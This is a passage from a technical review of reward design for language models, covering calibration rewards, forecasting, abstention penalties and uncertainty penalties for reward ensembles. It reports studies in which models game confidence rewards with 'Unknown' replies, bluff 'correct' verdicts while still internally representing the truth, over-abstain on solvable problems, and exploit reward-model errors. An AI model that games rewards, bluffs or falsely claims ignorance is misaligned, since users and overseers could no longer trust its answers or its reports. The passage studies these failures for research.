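The model gave up most often on hard questions, as the theory predicts, sometimes answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That reply is reasonable when the model has almost no chance of being right, but under the log version it is the best reply even when the chance is 60%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both hackable rewards in the table reduced accuracy to almost zero. They did little harm on an easier set, so a developer who tested only on easy questions could miss the problem. The difference in difficulty may also explain why Damani and colleagues saw no hacking on HotpotQA.

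A reward that meets the conditions can still train a model badly, because the conditions specify only which policy is best, not whether training will reach it. A model trained with one reward that met all of them had 33% accuracy on the easier problems in the difficult mathematics set, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correctness.

### What RLCR changed

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions lacked one of the two relevant paragraphs, and another third lacked both. The model reasoned, answered, analysed what might be wrong with its answer, and then stated its confidence. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each. They also measured discrimination, the probability that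 a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy on six unfamiliar datasets | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL (correctness only) | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
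| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Damani and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary RL hurts calibration holds on the unfamiliar datasets but not on HotpotQA, where calibration error fell because the model remained very confident while becoming more accurate. Averages can also make an overconfident model look well calibrated, as happened on a set of common-sense questions. The ordinary RL model stated 85 to 100% confidence on almost everything and happened to get about 90% of those questions right. RLCR's error of 0.21 on the unfamiliar datasets is a large improvement, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

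Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the RLCR model's responses raised its error only from 0.03 to 0.09.

Later experiments found that RLCR can reduce accuracy, although the theory gives no reason to expect this. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary RL, RLCR reduced accuracy on similar problems by less than a percentage point for Qwen3-8B, two points for an older Qwen model, and seven points (from 59.5% to 52.1%) for a Llama model.

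### Confidence in the reasoning, and in several answers

Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence that its reasoning is sound. The method penalises any gap between this figure and the model's confidence in its answer when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On unfamiliar datasets, calibration error fell from 0.20 under RLCR to 0.16 for the older Qwen model and from 0.28 to 0.19 for the Llama model, and most of the lost accuracy returned.

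However, this reward doesn't check the reasoning. When a model guesses correctly from faulty reasoning, it earns the most by stating full confidence in both its answer and its reasoning, so its stated confidence in the reasoning may be little more than another estimate of whether the answer is right. The extra penalties also mean that the model no longer does best by stating its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model has a 60% chance of being right, it does best to state about 48%. Since most models are overconfident on unfamiliar questions, some of the improvement may come from the penalties lowering stated confidence.

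Another limitation of RLCR is that it covers only one answer. If a model gives tuberculosis as its diagnosis with 40% confidence, we learn nothing about the other 60%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list several answers with a confidence for each, all from one chain of reasoning. In one example, the model considers a patient who is coughing blood and gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences:

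$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}a_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-a_i)^2$$

If the model states its true confidences, its expected reward rises with each listed answer's chance of being right, so its best strategy is to list the most likely answers. The list, with its confidences, is closer to a belief state than a single confidence is, though it covers only the answers listed.

On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, the model trained with the new method listed three diagnoses per response, of which 0.77 were correct on average. Three separate responses from an RLCR model contained 0.65 correct diagnoses on average, often repeated the same diagnosis, and took nearly three times as much text. But the first diagnosis on the new model's list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, where only one answer is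 correct, the new method did slightly better on both measures.

### Forecasting real events

Future events are a good test of confidence rewards because the model cannot look up the outcome and even an excellent forecaster remains uncertain. For a yes-or-no question about the world, the model also reports only a probability, with no separate answer that it could get wrong on purpose, so even the log score is safe from confidence reward hacking.

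In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, trained an open 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on 7,076 questions built from news stories. For one question, the model had articles published up to 15 January 2026 and had to give the probability that the US would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March. They ran the training five times, each with a different strictly proper score as the reward, and tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

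The average Brier score fell from 0.186 before training to 0.165 with the Brier reward. Since 28.5% of the test events happened, stating 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. Stating one's true confidence is the best strategy under all five rewards, but they produced different forecasters. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log reward but only to 0.095 with a reward that depends mostly on probabilities near 50%. That reward hardly distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%, so it teaches little about unlikely events. The comparison uses only one training run per reward, so small differences may be due to chance.

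Models can also learn to look for better evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search a news archive before forecasting and to return to the same question on several dates. On each date, it could see only articles published by then, and it received a Brier reward based on the eventual outcome. On 230 later events, its accuracy at picking the outcome rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score, here the sum of squared errors across all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

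To separate the effects of better evidence and better judgement, Ye and colleagues took the articles that the model had retrieved before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search. Every model forecast slightly better with the articles retrieved after training, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06, and it still did better by 0.035 with no articles. RL therefore improved both the model's search and its ability to turn evidence into probabilities. Most of the gain came from the latter, and some of that was a better default forecast, made without any articles.

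The training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper score. GRPO normally divides each response's score by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. Their Brier rewards are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes this difference, so the cases where the event doesn't happen no longer count enough to balance the more frequent cases where it does. Training then pushes the model towards 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2/4), or about 94%, by Ye and colleagues' formula. In their experiments, dividing by the spread made the probabilities worse while leaving accuracy about the same. Damani and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues also left this step out.

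Most of these studies train on events that have already happened. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may have seen the outcomes in pretraining, and would then be recalling them rather than forecasting. Ye and colleagues avoided this by training only on events that came after their model's release. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on events whose outcomes are not yet known and gives a Brier reward once they are. It reports improvement over eight consecutive days of training.

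In open-ended forecasts, where the model must name the outcome, hard questions can again provide too little incentive to find the answer. Under RLCR, a right answer given with confidence $c$ earns only $2c$ more than a wrong one, or 0.1 at 5% confidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) identified a similar weakness in training on the Brier score alone. Adding a separate reward for accuracy improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score, and the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples.

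### A belief or a way of writing numbers?

A model could earn much of the calibration reward with a habit, such as writing 60% where it used to write 95%. This would reduce calibration error without the model assessing its answers. To show that stated confidence expresses something the model represents about its answer, we need evidence that a habit could not produce.

RLCR raised discrimination on unfamiliar datasets from 0.54 to 0.68. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount would have left discrimination unchanged, so the model's confidence contained information about particular answers, even in subjects on which it had received no reward. That information may not concern the model's own knowledge, though. The model might have learned, for example, that questions about obscure people are usually hard for it.

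Results from other models look more like the habit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Calibration error fell, but discrimination did not improve. The model still chose from a few high numbers. On a harder set of problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues also got weaker results from Qwen3-8B, whose discrimination on HotpotQA rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

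Wang and colleagues' explanation is that RL changes the probability of writing a particular number in proportion to how often the model already writes it. Before RL, the models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of responses, so RL had little chance to reinforce low numbers when they would have received a higher reward. They therefore train the model to use the whole scale before RL starts. For example, if it solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, they train it to state 70% confidence in the right solutions and 20% in the wrong ones. This improved calibration and discrimination for all five RL methods they tried.

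Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found the same clustering and attributed it to sampling confidence as text. They reserved one token for high confidence and one for low, and calculated confidence from the tokens' relative probability, which training can adjust directly. The resulting values covered the full range. These two studies suggest that a model can fail to state a well-chosen number because it has difficulty learning to report one, so the failure doesn't show that it has no internal estimate.

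Another test is whether a model's confidence is consistent across samples. When Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model analyse the same answer several times, its confidence usually varied little. This is weak evidence, because a model that always wrote 60% would not vary at all. They also collected different answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each, which should total no more than 100% if only one answer can be right. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, although the model stated each confidence in a separate response and the reward never compared them. A model that wrote 60% for everything would reach 120% with only two answers. On unfamiliar datasets, though, the totals often exceeded 100%, so the coherence only partly extended beyond the training task. The same test would show little about Puri and colleagues' model on HotpotQA, because its training required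 the confidences in a list to add up to no more than 100%.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model, trained with RL to forecast, with a probe of its activations. The probe, which was trained to predict whether the model's forecasts would prove correct, had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. But the two were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, both scoring about 0.76. Stated confidence was therefore as informative as the probe, but on a distorted scale, where 93% corresponded to about 70%. The probe's better calibration also doesn't prove that the model had a better calibrated belief, because training fitted the probe to the outcomes.

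In a more telling test, Sarfati and colleagues changed the evidence by removing a news article or adding a misleading one. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. The two also tended to move together when the model's written reasoning had not changed. In a larger model from the same family, stated confidence was nearly the same whether or not the model reasoned first. Both results suggest that stated confidence comes largely from an internal assessment of the evidence, and that the written reasoning is a poor guide to that assessment.

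That assessment may exist before any calibration training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that such training mainly changed the network's last layers, and concludes that it improves how the model puts an existing signal into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models whose stated confidence was almost useless, although probes could still tell many of their right answers from wrong ones. On this account, a confidence reward mainly teaches a model to report an estimate it already has, and does less to improve the estimate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains models directly to state the figure that a probe reads from their activations.

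These comparisons are correlational, but testing Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement takes an intervention on the representation that the probe reads. If pushing that representation towards "this answer is wrong" lowered the model's stated confidence and also made it less willing to bet on the answer or quicker to look for more evidence, the stated confidence would be expressing a state that guides the model's other decisions. If only the stated confidence changed, the reward would have taught the model to report a signal that it doesn't otherwise use.

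## Can reward teach a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing?

A calibrated confidence score still leaves the user to decide which answers are too doubtful to rely on. Developers can instead train the model to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. A right-or-wrong reward discourages this, because a guess might earn a point and a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". The obvious remedy is to penalise wrong answers.

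### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

This is positive, and so better than abstaining, only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=3$ the threshold is 75%. On average, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2, one with a 60% chance loses 0.6, and a guess at a stranger's birthday loses almost 3.

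Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, which is the same rule written in terms of the threshold $t$, so $t=0.75$ gives $\lambda=3$. A developer can also avoid negative numbers by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, $c$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at $c$.

The penalty also changes what the model can learn from a single update. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the model learns nothing from three abstentions and one wrong guess, because all four score the same. With $\lambda=3$, the guess scores −3 and each abstention scores +1, so training directly reinforces "I don't know".

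### Telling a model about the penalty

A simpler approach is to explain the penalty in the prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this with eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told each model that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and asked it to maximise its expected score. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained even once at any penalty, although the models got 6 to 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses about 5 points per question by answering everything.

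Models also almost never abstained on school mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, some models abstained more often when the prompt mentioned a penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of these questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty and on 21% when the penalty was 100.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that training has ingrained the habit of answering. Overconfidence could explain part of the result, since a model that was 99.5% sure of every answer would be right to answer under the instructions. But it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3, facing a penalty of 5, once gave a wrong number after writing that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond better.

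### Training with the penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained two chat models on factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG, using a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with a reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer. These are the averages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG and three other question sets, with retrieved documents to consult.

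| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstaining counts as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstaining earns 0, errors lose 1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the reward that ignored abstention, the penalty lowered the model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and its error rate by 29 points. Abstaining at random on 37% of the questions would have lowered accuracy by about 19 points, so the model was choosing to abstain on questions it would probably have got wrong. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

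This reward worked without labels marking which questions were hard. As training went on, the model abstained more on questions where every sampled response was wrong or an abstention, and less where at least one was right. Wei and colleagues tested a supervised method that does need labels. It samples 256 answers to each question and, if none is right, trains the model to reply "I don't know". On grade-school mathematics, which this training did not include, the resulting model abstained on 91% of problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83% right before training. The model trained with the reward got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

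Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which raises the threshold to 75%, and a reward of -0.5, which lowers it to 25%. On CRAG, the 0.5 reward reduced wrong answers from 19% to 16% but also reduced right answers from 57% to 50%. They concluded that the reward for abstaining should be 0. However, they compared the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which is how the neutral reward scores answers. If each wrong answer counted three times, the model trained with the 0.5 reward would score higher. The right reward for abstaining therefore depends on how much harm an error does.

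Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They began with logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. A penalty of 1 cut a small Qwen model's wrong answers from about 15% to a few per cent, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics.

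| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced errors by 2.5 percentage points and right answers by 19. If the two models differed only in which answers they withheld, the extra answers withheld at a penalty of 10 would have been right about 88% of the time. Withholding them would frustrate someone who wanted help with homework, but 88% is below the 91% threshold, so abstaining was the better policy under that reward. When an error loses 5 points, the model trained with a penalty of 5 scores no better than the one trained with a penalty of 1.

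A model that states its confidence can also abstain, by answering only when its confidence is above a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with a model trained by RLCR, the calibration reward, and found that training a model to abstain directly earned more reward whenever errors carried a penalty. They had less success training one model to handle every penalty. When they mixed penalties during training and stated the one that applied in the prompt, the model's abstention rate varied by only 8 points across penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

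### When "I don't know" takes over

A harsh penalty can also make a model abstain when the threshold does not justify it. In the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led the model to abstain on everything. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300. It continued to abstain on more than 95% of the harder ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov examined such a collapse problem by problem, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics. Before RL, 70% of the model's answers were right, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 2.3. With four times that penalty, the model ended two separate runs abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

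With a penalty of 2.9, which puts the threshold at 75%, the model continued to answer 94% of problems. Its accuracy had risen past 75% within the first 40 steps. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the others. The threshold formula applies to each question separately, but training mostly changed how willing the model was to answer in general, and this willingness depended only a little on the particular problem.

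In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model may not recover from such a collapse. If it abstains 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight samples contain only abstentions, and the model learns nothing from them. More generally, they prove that the gradient of the expected reward shrinks towards zero as any one outcome, even a poor one, becomes almost certain.

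They demonstrated this in a maze game. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, $c$ for retreating to a safe square, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. With $c=0.1$, standard RL almost eliminated retreating. With $c$ at 0.3 or more, the agent soon retreated every time. A language model trained on mathematics with a reward of $c=0.4$ for abstaining likewise ended up abstaining on every training problem.

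To avoid the trap, Arora and colleagues replace the expected reward with a different objective for each problem:

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The logarithm of $p_S$ falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training still pushes the model strongly towards solving the problem. Suppose a model abstains 99% of the time and succeeds 1% of the time, with $c=0.4$. In a simplified setup with one adjustable score for each outcome, the gradient towards success is about 0.006 under the expected reward and 0.59 under the new objective.

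However, this objective has a slightly different optimum. Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly and can choose only how often to answer. If $p$ is at least $c$, it does best to answer every time, as before. If $p$ is lower, it does best to answer a fraction $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of the time instead of never. With $c=0.8$ and $p=0.1$, it would still guess 22% of the time. In practice it may guess less, because a group of samples with no successes pushes the model only towards abstaining.

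Arora and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model with five instructions of increasing caution, from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 points. So one model can learn to adjust its caution to the prompt, even though Mohamadi and colleagues' version barely did. The caution also carried over to unanswerable questions in subjects such as history and medicine. In those subjects, a score out of 1 that counts both missed and unnecessary abstentions as errors rose from 0.47 with a mildly cautious instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one.

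In Minesweeper, rewarding caution even improved success. An agent that earned 0.5 for surviving without finishing the board completed 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for an agent that earned nothing for surviving. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution kept the agent in positions from which it could still win. This result is evidence about caution in general, since surviving a game is not the same as admitting ignorance.

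The way the algorithm scales scores can also cancel the effect of the designer's chosen penalty. Standard GRPO divides scores by their spread. If seven of eight samples abstain and one answers, the answer then scores about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues, cited by Bottman and Oblomkov, showed that this moves the confidence threshold for answering to 50% when few samples contain an answer. A penalty of 10 would then lose most of its effect.

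### When the safe option is a bluff

In the maze, standard RL could learn a useful policy if the reward for retreating was lower than the agent's current success rate. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a similar condition for cases where the safe option is an unsupported claim.

Their example is a model that judges whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. It needs no evidence to answer "correct", because passing tests cannot show that a program has no bugs. The reward has two parts:

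- $b$ is the reward for answering "correct", which the model receives whether or not the program works.
- $r$ is the reward for answering "buggy" with an input that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects the input, the model earns nothing.

The third quantity, $p$, is the share of the model's attempts to show a bug that succeed, measured before RL. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. The baseline prediction is that honesty survives training if

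$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

With $b=0.3$, $r=0.51$ and $p=0.735$, an attempt earns 0.375 on average, which is 1.25 times the safe reward $b$, so the model should stay honest. The abstention threshold is a special case of the same condition, $pr>b$. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward gives $b=\lambda$ for "I don't know" and $r=1+\lambda$ for a right answer, so the condition becomes $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Here the safe option is to say "I don't know", so a model that collapses to it falsely claims ignorance.

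Most of the experiments used a logic task that works like the code task. The model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a given statement follows from them. To show that it doesn't follow, the model must list every statement that does. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of $b$ for answering "follows" without a valid proof, so that a bluffing model would give that answer.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. This is good evidence for a prediction made from measurements before training, but it is narrow. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, many results come from a single run, and the tasks are artificial. In the code task, for example, running the available tests would have exposed every bug.

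Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest. Checking helps because the model gets better at honest attempts during training, which raises the ratio. Honesty depends on whether these attempts improve before bluffing replaces them, which is the race in the paper's title.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation by comparing the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with probability $p$. The lottery gave the same average reward at the start but no incentive to improve. On the simpler version of the logic task, with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker became less honest and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts 68 to 85% of the time. All four trained with the lottery collapsed. Since the starting incentive was the same, the difference came from rewarding valid attempts in particular.

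### The early dip and the ceiling

The baseline condition considers only programs that contain a bug. On programs that work, "correct" is the right answer, and training rightly reinforces it. The same parameters produce the verdict on both kinds of program, so this also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct. Allowing for this effect, an average training step makes the model more honest only if

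$$\tilde p\,r>(1+\kappa)\,b,\quad\text{where}\quad \kappa=\frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}$$

$W_t$ is the sum of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy programs, and $W_o$ is the same sum over the working ones, where $h$ is the probability that the model answers "buggy" on a program. A program adds 0.25 if the model is evenly split on it and nothing if the model always gives the same verdict. $\tilde p$ is the success rate with each program weighted by $h(1-h)$. The coupling $s$ measures how strongly an update on a working program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. Here $c$ is the reward for the right verdict on a working program minus the reward for the wrong one, not the abstention reward from earlier. In the code task, $c$ equals $b$.

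For one 3-billion-parameter coding model, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 and $s$ was 0.89 before RL, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. With $p$ as the ordinary success rate, $pr/b$ therefore had to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. Once the model consistently calls working programs correct, $W_o$ and $\kappa$ fall towards zero and the baseline condition applies again. A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore become less honest at first and then recover.

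These are the coding model's results after 100 steps.

| Ratio $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy | Working programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model had stopped calling any buggy program buggy by step 30 and was still recovering at step 100. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the working programs from training, so that $\kappa$ was zero, this dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model was calling every program buggy, including the ones that worked.

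The bottom row of the table shows the opposite problem. When the reward for the honest verdict on buggy programs is too large, the model also becomes more likely to call working programs buggy. Measurements before RL predicted a limit at a ratio of about 2.2, and at a ratio of 3 the model called more than half of the working programs buggy. If the two kinds of program were equally common, its overall accuracy would be 69%, compared with 73% before RL. A developer who measured only how many bugs the model found would see a great improvement. On the simpler logic task, the predicted limit was about 4, above every ratio tested, and excessive rewards did little harm.

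### Generous pay, then a cut

If checking improves the model's honest attempts, a developer can give them a large reward at first and a smaller one later. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend lowering the reward only once the trained model succeeds often enough to keep the ratio above 1 with the smaller reward.

On the simpler logic task, training a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 raised its success rate from 77% to 87%. The researchers then cut the reward to a level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95, but the higher success rate made the ratio 1.06. Over the next 100 steps, the model gave the honest verdict between 89 and 99% of the time. Models trained with the lower reward from the start had fallen to between 6 and 48% before recovering.

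On a harder version, the generous phase rewarded only valid proofs and valid lists, not bluffs. After the reward was cut, three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78 and 82%. Three runs given the lower reward throughout fell to between 4 and 15% honest and ended between 20 and 47%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the schedule, because its generous phase added 200 training steps and the other three runs were still improving when they stopped.

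Generous rewards also helped without a checker. After a generous phase with the lottery, the model's success rate was still only 76%, and its honesty fell to 29% after the reward cut. But training after the cut used the checker, and the model recovered to 83%. The recommended rule may therefore be stricter than necessary.

### What the collapsed models still represented

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined whether models that had stopped giving the honest verdict still distinguished the two kinds of problem internally. On the simpler logic task, they fitted a probe to the pre-RL model's activations after it had read the question but before it began to answer. The probe was 99% accurate. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

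When a problem in which the statement followed was paired with one in which it didn't, the probe still scored the first higher in 92 to 99% of pairs, depending on the model. But the scores had shifted. A positive score was supposed to mean "follows" and a negative one "doesn't follow". In the collapsed models, problems in which the statement didn't follow had average scores between +2 and +13, while those in which it did averaged between +22 and +27. With its original cutoff, the probe therefore misclassified 55 to 98% of the problems in which the statement didn't follow. An experimenter who looked only at these classifications could conclude that the model had come to believe its false answers.

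The remaining separation is good evidence that the collapse did not erase the distinction. Bottman and Oblomkov argue that this justifies the word "bluffing", since the models still represent the truth they no longer report. A simpler description also fits the result. Before RL, the coupling on this task was close to 1, so an update moved the verdict on every problem by about the same amount. If training mainly added the same push towards "follows" everywhere, the model's own output probabilities might still rank the problems correctly, even while it gave them all the same verdict. The probe would then have found only a shifted standard for saying "follows", without a separate judgement hidden behind the answer.

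On either description, the models had kept information they could use again. In the runs that became less honest and then recovered, the original probe with its original cutoff classified more than 90% of problems correctly at the end.

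## What happens when uncertainty is penalised or information is rewarded?

A reward for abstaining depends on what a model says when it is unsure. Designers can also make the reward depend on the uncertainty itself. An agent penalised for uncertainty learns to avoid choices whose value is in doubt, while an agent rewarded for reducing it learns to look for evidence.

### Deducting for doubt

Uncertainty penalties come from offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try actions itself. Suppose hospital records show that all three patients who took a new drug recovered, while 80% of the thousand who took an older one did. An agent that went only by recovery rates would give everyone the new drug. Conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method that *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes as background, lowers the estimated value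 of actions that the data do not cover.

RLHF has a similar problem, because RL can push the policy towards replies unlike any in the comparisons that trained the reward model. A single reward model gives each reply a score but no sign of how reliable the score is. Developers can instead train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Coste and colleagues tested the following rule in 2024:

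$$\tilde r=\hat\mu-\lambda\hat\sigma^2$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the ensemble's average score for a reply, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They also tested the plain average and the lowest score in the ensemble.

Suppose a user asks about the dose of a drug. One reply gives an exact figure, and eight of ten reward models score that reply 10 while the other two score it 0. A more cautious reply tells the user to check the label, and five of the models score it 5 while the other five score it 7. The variance of the scores is 16 for the exact reply and 1 for the cautious one.

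| Rule | Exact reply | Cautious reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8 | 6 |
| Penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Penalty with $\lambda=0.25$ | 4 | 5.75 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 5 |

The preferred reply changes when $\lambda$ passes about 0.13. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all these rules approximate one formula. They imagine an opponent who can make the scores worse, but who pays a cost for departing from what the ensemble reported. The reward that survives this opponent is

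$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]\approx\hat\mu-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the price the opponent pays. A very high price gives the average, and a price near zero gives the lowest score. The approximation is exact for bell-shaped scores but can go badly wrong for others. With $\beta=0.5$ it gives the exact reply −8, although no reward model scored it below 0. The full formula gives about 0.8.

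The same mathematics can also produce a bonus for uncertainty. If the designer averages over the possible rewards in a particular Bayesian way, without an opponent, the variance term becomes positive. The minus sign therefore comes from a concern that the policy will exploit the reward models' mistakes, not from uncertainty alone.

### When the penalty works

The penalty is useful only if the ensemble's members disagree on the replies they score wrongly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that conservative rules substantially reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors in Coste and colleagues' experiments, particularly when the preference labels were noisy. But it also cites a 2022 finding by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. They attributed this partly to fine-tuning every member from the same language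 model. If all ten reward models in the example overrated exact figures and gave the exact reply a score of 10, the variance would be zero and there would be no penalty.

Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues estimate that with five members, the typical error in the variance is about 71% of its true value. The usual training data make calibration harder, because a reply that 51% of raters prefer and one that 99% prefer can get the same label, "preferred". Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the raters' degree of confidence and training the reward model with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

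Later work applies the idea in other forms. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises replies whose internal features are unusual compared with those of replies from the model before RL. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward in an ensemble when training on preferred and rejected replies.

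Caution early in training does not guarantee safety later. Sahoo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preferences at three levels of conservatism, then used RL to raise its average score from three reward models. Their measure of reward-hacking damage was 31 at the least conservative setting, 43 at the middle one and 146 at the most conservative. This is weak evidence, because three settings would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The experiment also tested a different kind of caution from penalising uncertainty, since the early training kept the model close to its starting point and the later reward was not reduced when the reward models disagreed.

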